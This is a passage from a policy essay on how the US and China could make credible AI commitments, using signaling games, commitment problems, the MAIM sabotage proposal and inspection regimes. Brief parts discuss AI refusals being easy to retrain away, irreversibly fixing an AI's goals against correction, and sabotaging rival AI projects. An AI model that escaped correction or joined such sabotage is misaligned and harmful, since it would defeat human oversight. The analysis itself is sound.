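So the first deal has to be worth between 15% and 18% of the main one. At 40% trust, anything from half of the main deal to all of it would work. Kydd is right that a suitable first step always exists, but distrust makes that step small and the range of workable sizes narrow, and no government can measure the stakes of a chip sale to within three percentage points.

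*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. A computer randomly made each player sincere or hostile and told players only the odds that their partner was sincere. The players then played two rounds for small sums of money. The first-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the second-round stakes to double them.

Middling stakes worked best, as Kydd had predicted. When the first round was worth very little, many hostile players cooperated so they could exploit their partner later, and fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals came from sincere players. When the first round was worth double, that share was nearly 85%, but many sincere players were too afraid to cooperate.

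Cooperation was much rarer than in the model, however. Even with good odds and well-chosen stakes, two sincere players cooperated in the second round only 54% of the time. With poor odds and middling stakes, they failed 60% to 80% of the time. Many players were more pessimistic than the evidence justified, and those who refused to cooperate were worse at guessing whether their partner was sincere.

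Foreign ministers may do better than students playing for a dollar, though they also have the habits of mind that Holsti and Jervis described. If they resemble the students at all, overcoming a hostile record will take more than the single extra step in the worked example.

### Osgood's plan for small steps

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction (GRIT), a way for rivals to begin reducing tension when neither trusts the other enough to negotiate. One side announces a small conciliatory step and takes it without waiting for anything in return. According to the Basel Peace Office, the steps get bigger if the rival reciprocates.

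Announcing the step in advance matters because a rival like Dulles would otherwise attribute it to weakness or a shortage of money. The announcement also makes it slightly harder for the sender to back out, since everyone will notice if the step doesn't happen.

*Just GRIT and Bear It*, from Italy's Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI), says that Kennedy and later George H. W. Bush used GRIT (graduated reciprocation in tension reduction) with Moscow, and recommends it for arms control with Russia today. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, also revisits unilateral initiatives.

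Any believer in the deterrence model would object that the rival will accept each concession and give nothing back. Osgood's answer was to keep each concession too small to endanger the side making it, and to keep the means to retaliate.

Laboratory findings support GRIT more than the objection suggests. In one experiment, people played a repeated game against a simulated partner and cooperated more when the partner followed GRIT, even when they moved second and could safely have exploited the partner. In another experiment, with 120 people, it made no difference whether the partner also followed a tit-for-tat rule.

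Having been firm beforehand may help a country that turns to conciliation. In *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976) had 60 women play against a simulated opponent whom they could fine ten points for not cooperating. The opponent retaliated with between zero and 20 points, and later began to make honest promises. Women who had faced an equal, ten-point retaliation cooperated more at first than those who had faced a five-point or 20-point one. Chinese officials don't see the US chip controls as a proportionate response to anything, so the United States can't take comfort from this result.

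A more serious problem for GRIT is that a step small enough to be safe is often small enough for a bluffing state to take too. Quek's participants gave no credit to most signals that required little sacrifice. The best defence of GRIT is that the steps grow. A bluffing state that keeps matching them has to sacrifice more each time, and at some point it must either stop or behave as a sincere state would. If three small steps bring no response, the side that went first has lost little and has some evidence about its rival.

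### What a cheat would lose by each AI signal

In 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology applied the four kinds of cost to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. They counted public commitments to test models as tied hands, investment in testing facilities as a sunk cost, keeping account of the chips in data centres as an instalment cost, and research into models whose workings people can understand as a reducible cost.

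These actions do take effort, but several of them would be no harder for a government that was bluffing than for a sincere one. A government that planned to dominate the world with AI would want good testing facilities and would certainly want to understand its own models. Chip accounting is more promising, because a bluffing government would have to keep accounting for its chips while trying to hide a secret project.

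Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, asked how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a huge lead in AI to destroy them as independent states. They think sunk and instalment costs are nearly useless for this. An aggressive United States would gain even more than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm until it was ready, so, like the cheat who stands to gain 15, it would accept any cost the restrained one accepted. A less costly signal may be enough for more modest agreements, such as one to warn each other of accidents, because there is less to gain by cheating.

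They also point out that a rival may need only enough confidence in American restraint to decide against a preventive attack, which could be far less than the two-thirds that cooperation required above.

The table grades five signals that an AI power could send. The grades are rough and assume the observer is a rival government.

| Action | What a cheat would lose | Could the other side see it? | Value as a signal |
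|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Some reputation, if anyone catches it | The pledge, but rarely whether the cheat keeps it | Low |
| Published safety tests | Very little, since the developer chooses the tests and the wording | The results, but not how the developer got them | Low |
| Delayed model | Sales, but not its own use of the model | The missing product, but not the work inside the company | Low for a state, higher for a company |
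| Opened facilities | The secrecy of whatever it does there | Yes, at the sites it opens | Moderate |
| Relaxed chip controls | Part of its lead | Yes, when the chips arrive | Highest, if it has no other motive |

A pledge constrains a leader only if somebody will punish him for breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the country seemed to benefit. The breach also has to be visible. The US and Chinese governments share a rule that humans should be involved in military decisions, but neither can easily check whether the other's officers follow it. A pledge would be more credible if it included a date and a number, or if Congress had written it into law.

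Developers usually publish safety tests in a system card, a document that reports how they tested a model and what they found. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review of the card for two of Anthropic's 2026 models, concluded that it disclosed several ways in which safety had got worse, but quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The same researchers found something similar in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Both companies deserve credit for disclosing bad news that a determined cheat would have left out. But a reader in Beijing can't repeat the tests, and may be more struck by the model's hacking ability than by the developer's candour about it.

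Delaying a model costs more. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology partners so that they could strengthen their defences first. This is decent evidence that Anthropic will give up sales for safety. It is much weaker evidence of goodwill towards China, because an American company still had the model and could choose who used it. A pause in training would deprive a cheat of something it wants, but outsiders would find the pause hard to see.

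It is also unclear whether a company's restraint reflects its government's intentions or only its own. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power. Chinese officials may therefore blame Washington for what American companies do, but they would be unwise to treat a company's restraint as a sign of Washington's intentions, because no company can promise what its government will do.

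As with the factory, opening facilities to outsiders is riskier for a cheat than for a sincere state. A cheat risks exposure, while a sincere developer risks some trade secrets, which is why CSET warns of a tension between transparency and security. But a cheat can open its innocent sites and keep the others closed. Even an honest tour may reveal little about a state's intentions. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that governments can adapt civilian models for military use so cheaply that it is hard to tell what a rival intends by building them.

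Relaxing chip controls looks like the best of the five. An American government that secretly wanted to hold China back would give away part of its lead, and Chinese buyers could count the chips. China's equivalent would be lifting its limits on rare earth exports, since a bluffing Chinese government would lose one of its choke points. Both steps are also risky for a sincere government, so Kydd would advise starting with a limited quantity.

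Yet the United States has licensed sales of the H200 chip to China without winning much trust. One reason is that a cheat might have its own motives for selling, such as helping Nvidia or discouraging Chinese companies from making their own chips. Suppose a cheat would relax the controls 40% of the time, rather than the 10% assumed in the worked example. Relaxing them would then raise the observer's estimate from 14% to only 20%. Washington can also withdraw a licence, but it can't easily take back delivered chips, so deliveries should count for more than licences.

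Patell and Guest suggest a variation that would give a rival more leverage over the United States. America would keep a large number of its own AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If America broke its commitments, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This is a reducible cost, because America loses nothing as long as it keeps its commitments. They admit that the idea is far outside normal policy and that nobody knows how many chips would be enough. A country with a large enough lead in AI might be able to do without the chips, or might take them back.

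## Why might a sincere promise fail once one side pulls ahead?

Even if Chinese leaders were certain that the US government sincerely wanted to cooperate on AI, they would still have a reason to refuse. An agreement that suits both countries today may no longer suit the United States in three years if American developers have pulled far ahead by then, and no court could make the United States keep its word. This commitment problem also gives American leaders a reason to doubt a promise from China.

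### Why a rising state can't promise to stay modest

Political scientists worked out the problem by asking why states fight. War is destructive, so there is nearly always a settlement both sides would prefer. Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that two states can know this and understand each other's motives perfectly, yet still fight because one can't credibly promise how it will behave once it is stronger.

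Suppose two states, A and B, share something worth 100 a year. If they fought now, each would have an even chance of winning all of it for good, but the war would permanently destroy a fifth of its value, so each could expect 40 a year. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40. But A's army is growing, and from next year it would win 90% of the time. A could then expect 72 a year from a war and would accept no settlement worth less, leaving B with at most 28. If B cares enough about later years, it does better to attack now and expect 40.

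A, the rising power, would gladly promise an even split forever, and B would gladly accept if anything could hold A to it. A may be sincere when it promises, but next year it will be able to get more just by asking, because B will no longer dare to fight. B can therefore doubt the promise without believing that A will ever attack. In Fearon's words, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" later.

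Fearon's main example is 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing power. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but he thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He claims only that this problem made German leaders more willing to risk a world war, not that it caused the war by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the danger comes from shifts in power that are large and fast compared with what a war would destroy. If the states in the example above are patient, B would attack if it expected A's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half of the prize instead of a fifth, no rise would be large enough to make B attack. Even if A were certain to win, it could expect only 50 from fighting, so it would settle for 50, and B would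 have no reason to attack.

A war between the United States and China could turn nuclear and destroy far more than half of what they are competing for, so on Powell's reasoning an ordinary American lead in AI shouldn't drive China to war. The danger returns if AI would let one side win a later war with few losses and no fear of retaliation, since the stronger state could then demand nearly everything. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to this case and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence, mostly because of commitment problems.

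Better information does not always prevent war. Powell points out that Britain grew more confident about Hitler's aims in 1939 and went to war because it was unwilling to accept them. If American and Chinese officials understood each other perfectly, they might find that their fears were justified.

Powell also discusses bargaining over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights. Advanced chips are similar, because selling them strengthens the buyer in the next round of talks. Powell explains that such concessions need not lead to war if each one shifts the balance only slightly, which is another argument for relaxing chip controls in small steps.

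### A repeated game with a prize for cheating

Repeated dealings should help governments keep their agreements, because one that breaks an agreement loses the benefits of later cooperation. A simple game shows when that loss is enough to make a government keep its word.

In each period, two governments each get 3 if both keep an AI agreement and 1 if they compete. The first to betray the other gets 5 in that period, and they compete in every later period. Both governments value a payoff 90% as much if it comes one period later.

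- Keeping faith is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 30.
- Betrayal is worth 5 at once and 1 in every later period, which adds up to 14.

Both governments therefore keep the agreement. They need not like each other, since each can see that the other would lose by cheating.

Now suppose betrayal also has a chance, *q*, of giving the betrayer a permanent lead worth 10 a period. A secret project might, for example, produce a much stronger AI system before the other side could respond. If this works, betrayal is worth 5 + 90 = 95, and if it doesn't, betrayal is worth 14. On average it is worth 14 + 81*q*, which is more than the 30 from cooperating once *q* is above about 20%. Then each government would gain by cheating, and each knows this about the other, so neither has a reason to sign. They compete from the start and get 10 each over time instead of 30.

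The table shows how the tipping point moves when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Cooperation fails once *q* passes |
|---|---|
| Original game | 20% |
| Later payoffs count for more (99% instead of 90%) | 22% |
| A failed betrayal leaves the betrayer with 0 a period instead of 1 | 28% |
| The lead is worth 5 a period instead of 10 | 44% |
| The lead lasts five periods, then competition resumes | 48% |
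| The lead lasts two periods, then competition resumes | Never |

Whether the promise fails depends mostly on how long the lead lasts and how much it is worth. A lead of two periods would tempt neither government, even if betrayal were certain to produce it. Patience usually helps sustain cooperation in repeated games, but it hardly helps here, because a patient government also cares more about a permanent lead. Fearon makes a similar point with two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. They can't keep the peace by threatening to punish a betrayal later, because the victim would be dead.

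The game also assumes that each government would enjoy dominating the other. A government that valued a lead no more than cooperation would almost never cheat. But to trust its promise, its rival would have to know this and expect it to stay true after that government took the lead.

### Why today's good behaviour says little about tomorrow's

*Demonstrating Restraint* examines that expectation. Patell and Guest begin with the hardest case, where only America has AI powerful enough to destroy a rival as an independent state. They call such destruction "trampling".

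One obstacle Patell and Guest identify to a believable promise of restraint is the power-shift problem: a signal sent today has to hold in a future where America is far stronger. America behaves well now partly because other countries can make trouble for it, so its present conduct is weak evidence of what it would do if they couldn't. Penalties would also deter it less. A sum of money that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed, and a bad reputation matters less to a country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. They think some deterrent would remain, because ruling the world as a tyrant is less attractive than out-inventing everyone, but that it probably wouldn't be enough.

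The type-shift problem is that America's intentions may change. New people may take office, or the same people may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held power on this scale, so a rival has no past behavior to judge by and may assume the worst.

The paper's appendices model this as a game. America, which may be restrained or aggressive, first sends a signal. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If it doesn't, America gets its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. A penalty for breaking the promise works only if it is at least as large as what an aggressive America would gain by trampling its rival. When it is that large, both kinds of America agree to the penalty and keep their word, so the rival never learns which kind it faces and doesn't need to know.

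The repeated game gives some idea of how large such a penalty might have to be. If betrayal were certain to bring the permanent lead, it would be worth 95 to America, compared with 30 for keeping the agreement. The penalty would therefore have to be at least 65, more than twice what the whole agreement is worth to America.

Another appendix calculates how much risk of a change of heart the rival can tolerate. The rival holds off from war as long as the chance that a restrained America turns aggressive is below the harm from war divided by the harm from being trampled. If war would do the rival 30 units of harm and being trampled would do 100, the limit is 30%. The appendix applies this rule to a case where the penalty already restrains an aggressive America, so a change of heart should make no difference. The rule makes more sense if the new leaders want dominance so badly that the penalty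 no longer deters them.

### Giving up the ability to cheat

America could avoid both problems by making trampling impossible. Patell and Guest call such a step a foreclosure guarantee. America might build AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities, such as designing superweapons, or systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them against other countries, even when the president asks.

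A rival that believed such a guarantee would have nothing left to fear, but Patell and Guest find serious difficulties with it. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's internal settings can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. The rival would have to check every advanced system it knew about and confirm that there were no secret ones. Even an AI system that designed no weapons could make scientific discoveries that led to them.

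The guarantee would also have to last from one generation of AI to the next, so each system would have to refuse to help build a successor without it. Patell and Guest warn that this could be dangerous, because many researchers think people must be able to change an AI system's goals to prevent accidents. A technique that permanently fixed respect for sovereignty could also be used to permanently fix a malicious goal.

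### What America could do now

Because complete guarantees are out of reach, Patell and Guest propose a package of weaker measures that America could begin soon. They expect any single measure to be inadequate but hope that several together might be enough.

The first proposal is diplomacy. Private assurances prove little, because an insincere government could give them too. But regular meetings give a rival repeated evidence about whether American aims are changing, and they let American officials find out whether the rival believes their assurances. Talks can also draw attention to uses of AI that would help both countries, such as curing diseases.

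America could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. It has already made similar pledges in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. This would be a modest signal, because models do not always follow their specifications and the government could change those specifications. Rules on government use could strengthen the signal a little by requiring audits whenever officials removed the safeguards and limiting who could use the altered model. Limits built into chips might be harder to remove, but that technology may take several more years.

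The remaining proposals concern who could order an attack and who would know about it. America could appoint officials with a record of restraint, adopt a policy against striking first, and give Congress fuller reports on Special Access Programs, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive secrets and would probably cover any weapons that AI invented. Congress could also insist that the president consult it before using force, and close the exceptions that let him withhold news of covert operations from most members.

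A law limiting a US president's power to strike first might not cover an AI-enabled attack. A 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and last only hours. Successive administrations have also argued that the usual limits did not apply to air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. A Chinese official who knew this history would probably not expect a new statute to stop a president determined to act.

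Some of these steps could backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly published rules for AI-designed superweapons, rivals might conclude that it expected to have some soon.

### Hostages, locks and kill switches

Patell and Guest also consider stronger mechanisms, but admit that America is very unlikely to accept them today. One is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that America would forfeit by breaking its promise. Their best example is the chips in a foreign country, from the previous section, because America could leave them there indefinitely and still use them. If America got the assets back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to break its promise. They suggest that prized historical artefacts might work better than money, since AI would not make such artefacts more abundant.

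Active shields, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s, are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. They would have to make up much of America's arsenal, since a rival would otherwise worry about the rest. They would also have to detect an attack correctly even if either side tried to fake or hide one. A simpler lock might stop a missile from working inside a particular country. It would only have to detect the missile's location, which is much easier than determining who started a war.

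The last idea is automatic degradation, such as a switch that cuts the power to America's military data centres if America strikes first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar mechanism, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But an enemy might fake evidence of an American strike to shut the data centres down, and America would want stronger assurance against false triggers as the penalty grew.

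### How uncertainty makes restraint easier to show

The paper reaches more hopeful conclusions when it relaxes its strictest assumptions. A rival will fear being trampled only if it believes that AI can give a decisive advantage, that America is on course to get one, and that America would use it that way. A real government will be unsure about all three.

Suppose Chinese leaders put the first at 70%, the second at 60% given the first, and the third at 60% given the other two. They would then see about a 25% chance of being trampled. If they would risk a preventive war at anything above 20%, that is high enough. Measures that lowered only the third figure, from 60% to 40%, would reduce the overall chance to about 17%. America would not need to prove its good intentions or put up a penalty as large as the gains from dominating the world.

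The promise may not have to last forever. If Chinese leaders expect to catch up within a few years, they only need to believe in American restraint until then.

This is the paper's most persuasive part, but uncertainty may help only temporarily. If AI keeps improving, a rival could become much more confident that a decisive advantage is possible and that America is about to get it. In the example, raising those two figures to 90% would put the chance of trampling back above 30%, even after the reassurance. A promise of restraint would then be hardest to believe just before America gained the advantage.

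### The alternative of threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, thinks trust is the wrong goal. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), he and Khoja argue that states can't trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. They say American assurances of peaceful intent would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could deliberately build trust by showing restraint.

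In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predicted that great powers would sabotage any rival project that seemed about to produce superintelligence. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) draws on this earlier proposal. It agrees that such a standoff may arise by default, and describes how sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

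In the repeated game, MAIM lowers the chance of winning the prize for cheating but doesn't change the prize itself. If a secret project had a 50% chance of producing a permanent lead, and sabotage would stop nine such projects out of ten, *q* would fall to 5%. Betrayal would then be worth about 18, and both governments would keep the agreement without trusting each other. Hendrycks and Khoja see this as a route to cooperation, since a state that can disrupt its rival's projects can also enforce a treaty.

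But the threat must also be believable. Fearon notes that a declining state has its own commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later rather than giving in, it would not need to attack now. A Chinese threat to bomb an American data centre would raise the same doubt, because carrying it out could start a nuclear war. A threat of cyberattacks is easier to believe, but the attacks might only delay a project.

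Sabotage also depends on finding the project in time, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* doubts that states can see a rival's progress well enough. MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to frontier development, identifies a related assumption in *Refining MAIM* (2025), that progress reaches some level outsiders can detect and interrupt before it leads to smarter-than-human systems. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that laboratories' security is poor enough for well-resourced states to obtain their information, that frontier data centres are too large and hot to shelter easily underground, and that most projections give rivals months or years to react.

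This reply is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. They say a country that fully automated AI research could soon leave its rivals far behind. For both claims to hold, the lead has to grow too fast for rivals to catch up but slowly enough for them to notice it and attack. A period of several months might meet both conditions, but that is a narrow range on which to base a policy.

The policy's purpose is also in question. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter statement of the proposal, describes MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and restrict rivals' ambitions. A Chinese reader might reasonably conclude that America intended to be the one doing the sabotage.

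### Would AI give anyone a decisive advantage?

Both *Demonstrating Restraint* and the MAIM proposal respond to an advantage that may never exist. To have it, a country would need to be able to attack a nuclear power and keep the expected retaliation to an acceptable level. A few surviving submarines could still destroy several cities, so the country would have to find or disable nearly all of the other side's weapons at once. Patell and Guest cite several researchers who doubt that AI could do this, including one who thinks the technical conditions make it unlikely. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) sees a lot of hype about how AI will transform deterrence, especially from people in the AI industry, and gives Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as an example.

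Another doubt is whether the lead would be large enough to matter. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney have pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a few months could be enough if AI took over AI research and progress suddenly accelerated. As evidence they quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who know the technology but also have a commercial interest in making it sound momentous.

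Even if faster progress gave a country far better AI, it would still have to build new weapons, test them and deploy them in large numbers, while its rival still had its missiles. Sceptics who doubt that an AI lead would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation seem to have the stronger case, though nobody can be confident about what a superintelligent system could invent.

These doubts matter for credibility because an agreement depends on what governments believe about *q*. If both think a decisive advantage is very unlikely, neither expects the other to gamble on getting one. But if Chinese leaders think American leaders believe one is achievable, they will expect America to cheat, even if they think that belief is mistaken.

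American leaders have made their promises harder to believe. Trump's slogan that "whoever wins AI wins" describes the kind of lead that most easily makes promises fail. A president who said publicly that no lead would last, and whose spending and military plans were consistent with that, could make more credible promises.

Smaller leads would still cause trouble. Austria and Germany worried about what a stronger Russia would demand in the Balkans, and China might worry that a stronger America would demand more on trade or Taiwan. But cutting the lead's value from 10 to 5 a period raises the tipping point from 20% to 44%, and America would not be tempted to cheat at all if both sides expected China to erase the lead within two periods.

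## How far can inspection replace trust in an AI agreement?

A promise about AI would matter less if each side could verify whether the other was keeping it. With perfect verification, Chinese leaders would not need to know whether an American president was sincere, because they could respond as soon as he cheated. In practice, governments, including some with nothing to hide, have often refused the inspections that would make an agreement safe for the other side.

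### Why honest governments turn inspectors away

Arms races waste money that both sides could keep if they agreed to arm less, yet such agreements are uncommon. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain this, because a state that means to comply can prove it by allowing inspections. But inspectors see more than they came to check. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show the other side how to attack it.

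In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state is tempted to arm and another watches it. Inspections must catch cheating often enough that it isn't worthwhile (the transparency requirement). They also must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement (the security requirement).

Suppose inspections must catch at least 60% of violations to deter cheating, and the inspected state can safely accept inspections that catch up to 75%. Any detection rate from 60% to 75% will then work. If that state can safely accept only 40%, no rate will work, and the arms race continues even though both states would prefer to stop. This is also a commitment problem, because the inspecting state can't credibly promise to ignore what its inspectors learn.

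In the same model, a workable agreement would always exist if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating. This would hold however much a state could gain by cheating, and the inspections would not have to be perfect.

Inspections went badly wrong in Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing UN inspectors. Nearly all the visits he obstructed were to places connected with his own safety, such as his palaces and the offices of the agency that guarded him. The inspectors had good reason to go there, because that agency was also responsible for concealing weapons programmes. But the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam, so he had good reason to refuse. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding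 weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so nobody needed inspectors to find them. A limit on bombers would have required inspectors because aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers. Britain did not want inspectors to discover how low its military stocks had fallen.

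Governments can also use security as an excuse to refuse inspection. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet leaders came to think their own military opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that this change of mind helped produce the 1987 missile treaty. The trade-off between inspection and security is therefore real but may be smaller than officials claim.

AI inspections could do harm in at least two ways. Someone who can examine a model closely enough to confirm how a company trained it may also be able to steal it. And a treaty that required both countries to list their data centres would give each a list of the other's targets. Chinese officials who have read American proposals to sabotage rival AI projects would probably recognise this risk.

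### Is AI too useful to control?

Almost every weapon shares technology with something civilian, but some weapons are much harder to regulate than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies and found that the difficulty depends on how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The second feature matters because inspectors of a widely used technology will also learn about many other things.

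| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships: agreements that relied on each side's own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the ban on biological weapons, which has no system for checking compliance. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that attack satellites. But a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration said inspections thorough enough to settle such questions could expose too much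 about other American systems.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because a military AI system may look just like a civilian one unless an inspector can study its inner workings, and those workings could reveal secrets about many other weapons and products. They suggest that governments limit how they use AI instead of what they possess. For example, two governments could agree not to use AI to hack each other's power grids. But a violation shows up only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for hacking, but limits on use don't help against a secret project that could produce a permanent lead.

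However, their verdict depends on what an agreement tries to limit. Inspectors enforcing a cap on all large training runs would not need to tell civilian runs from military ones. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman note that in the 1920s and 1930s the great powers could have checked a ban on all motor vehicles more easily than a ban on tanks, but they would have had to give up cars and lorries. A general cap on AI would also mean giving up large civilian benefits.

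Hardware is a more promising target for inspection than software. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the supply of AI chips with that of the civilian goods that can help make nuclear weapons. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. On that measure, chips should be easier to track than nuclear equipment. But nuclear plants are isolated from the rest of the economy, while one data centre may serve a bank, a hospital and an army, so even an agreement about chips would be harder to inspect safely than a nuclear one.

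### How often would inspectors have to succeed?

The repeated game gives a rough target for inspectors. In its original version, both governments keep the agreement as long as a breach has less than about a 20% chance of producing a lasting lead. Suppose an undetected breach has a 50% chance of producing one. Inspectors would then have to catch roughly 60% of breaches in time, because half of the remaining 40% would succeed, which is 20% of all breaches.

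| Chance that an undetected breach gives a lasting lead | Share of breaches inspectors must catch in time |
|---|---|
| 30% | 34% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 100% | 80% |

If the lead were worth half as much, the required chance of detection would fall from 60% to 11%. Both figures are well below the near-certainty that politicians tend to want from a treaty, but a breach counts as detected only if inspectors catch it before the cheat has secured its lead.

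False alarms make the target harder to meet. If there were a 5% chance in each period that a false alarm would end the agreement, keeping it would be worth about 24 instead of 30, and inspectors would have to catch about 76% of breaches. More sensitive inspections could therefore weaken the agreement if they also produced more false alarms.

A government also has to act on what its inspectors find. If it acted on only three-quarters of the violations they found, finding 80% of violations would have the same effect as finding 60% and acting on all of them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, complains that in past arms control Washington has tended to overlook violations to protect the agreement, and has gone on complying long after its opponents stopped. The temptation to overlook violations would be stronger in an AI agreement, because the evidence would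 often be technical and open to dispute.

### What could inspectors check now?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed survey of methods. It divides verification into four questions. Did a developer train and run its declared models as it claims? Do those models meet the agreed rules? Did any known data centre do undeclared work? Does anyone have a secret data centre? A cheat will look for the question that inspectors answer worst, so the 60% has to hold for that question, not just on average.

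Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence. Chips could keep records of their own work, devices could intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying.

In outline, a developer would declare its training runs and keep records of them. Inspectors would choose parts of those runs and repeat them on computers that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. They would then use power sensors to estimate the site's total computing and compare it with the total for the declared runs. If the site did much more computing than the developer declared, the developer may have been hiding something.

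If the estimate could be off by 10%, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of up to 10,000 of them. Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips running for several months as large-scale AI, so even a fairly small error could conceal a serious project.

The table gives a rough idea of what a rival government could learn with today's methods.

| What to check | What a rival could learn | What it could miss |
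|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Output of new chips, if the few manufacturers cooperate | Chips that smugglers or earlier buyers already hold |
| Large data centres | The location of many big sites, from satellites and spying | Disguised sites, or chips spread over many places |
| Power use | Roughly how busy a known site is | What it is working on |
| Training runs | What the developer declares and its staff reveal | Undeclared runs |
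| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | How a model behaves, if the developer gives access | Secret models and extra copies |
| Algorithmic progress | Published research and what staff reveal | Unpublished methods |
| Small hidden projects | Whatever spies or whistleblowers happen to find | Most of them |

Baker and colleagues leave small projects out of their main plan, partly because checking them would mean intruding on ordinary computers. They also point out that a few people can run a small project, so there may be nobody to blow the whistle.

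The methods that rely on people are the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues think a whistleblower programme could start without any new technology, although its success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around the devices and chip features until researchers have made substantial progress. Belfield expects the institutions that would run such checks to take years or decades to build.

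Using several inspection methods together would catch more violations. Three independent methods that each caught 30% of violations would together catch about 66%. But the methods might not be independent, since a government that can silence whistleblowers can probably also coach its staff for interviews.

Better tools might reduce the trade-off between transparency and security. In a post about *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as a method that proves a country is following the rules while both sides keep their most important secrets. A trusted computer might examine a model and report only whether it passed. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is hopeful that new tools can do this. Both governments would first have to be convinced that nobody had tampered with the computer,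 which is hard, but easier than trusting each other.

### A complete treaty on paper

MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which the researchers say could take decades.

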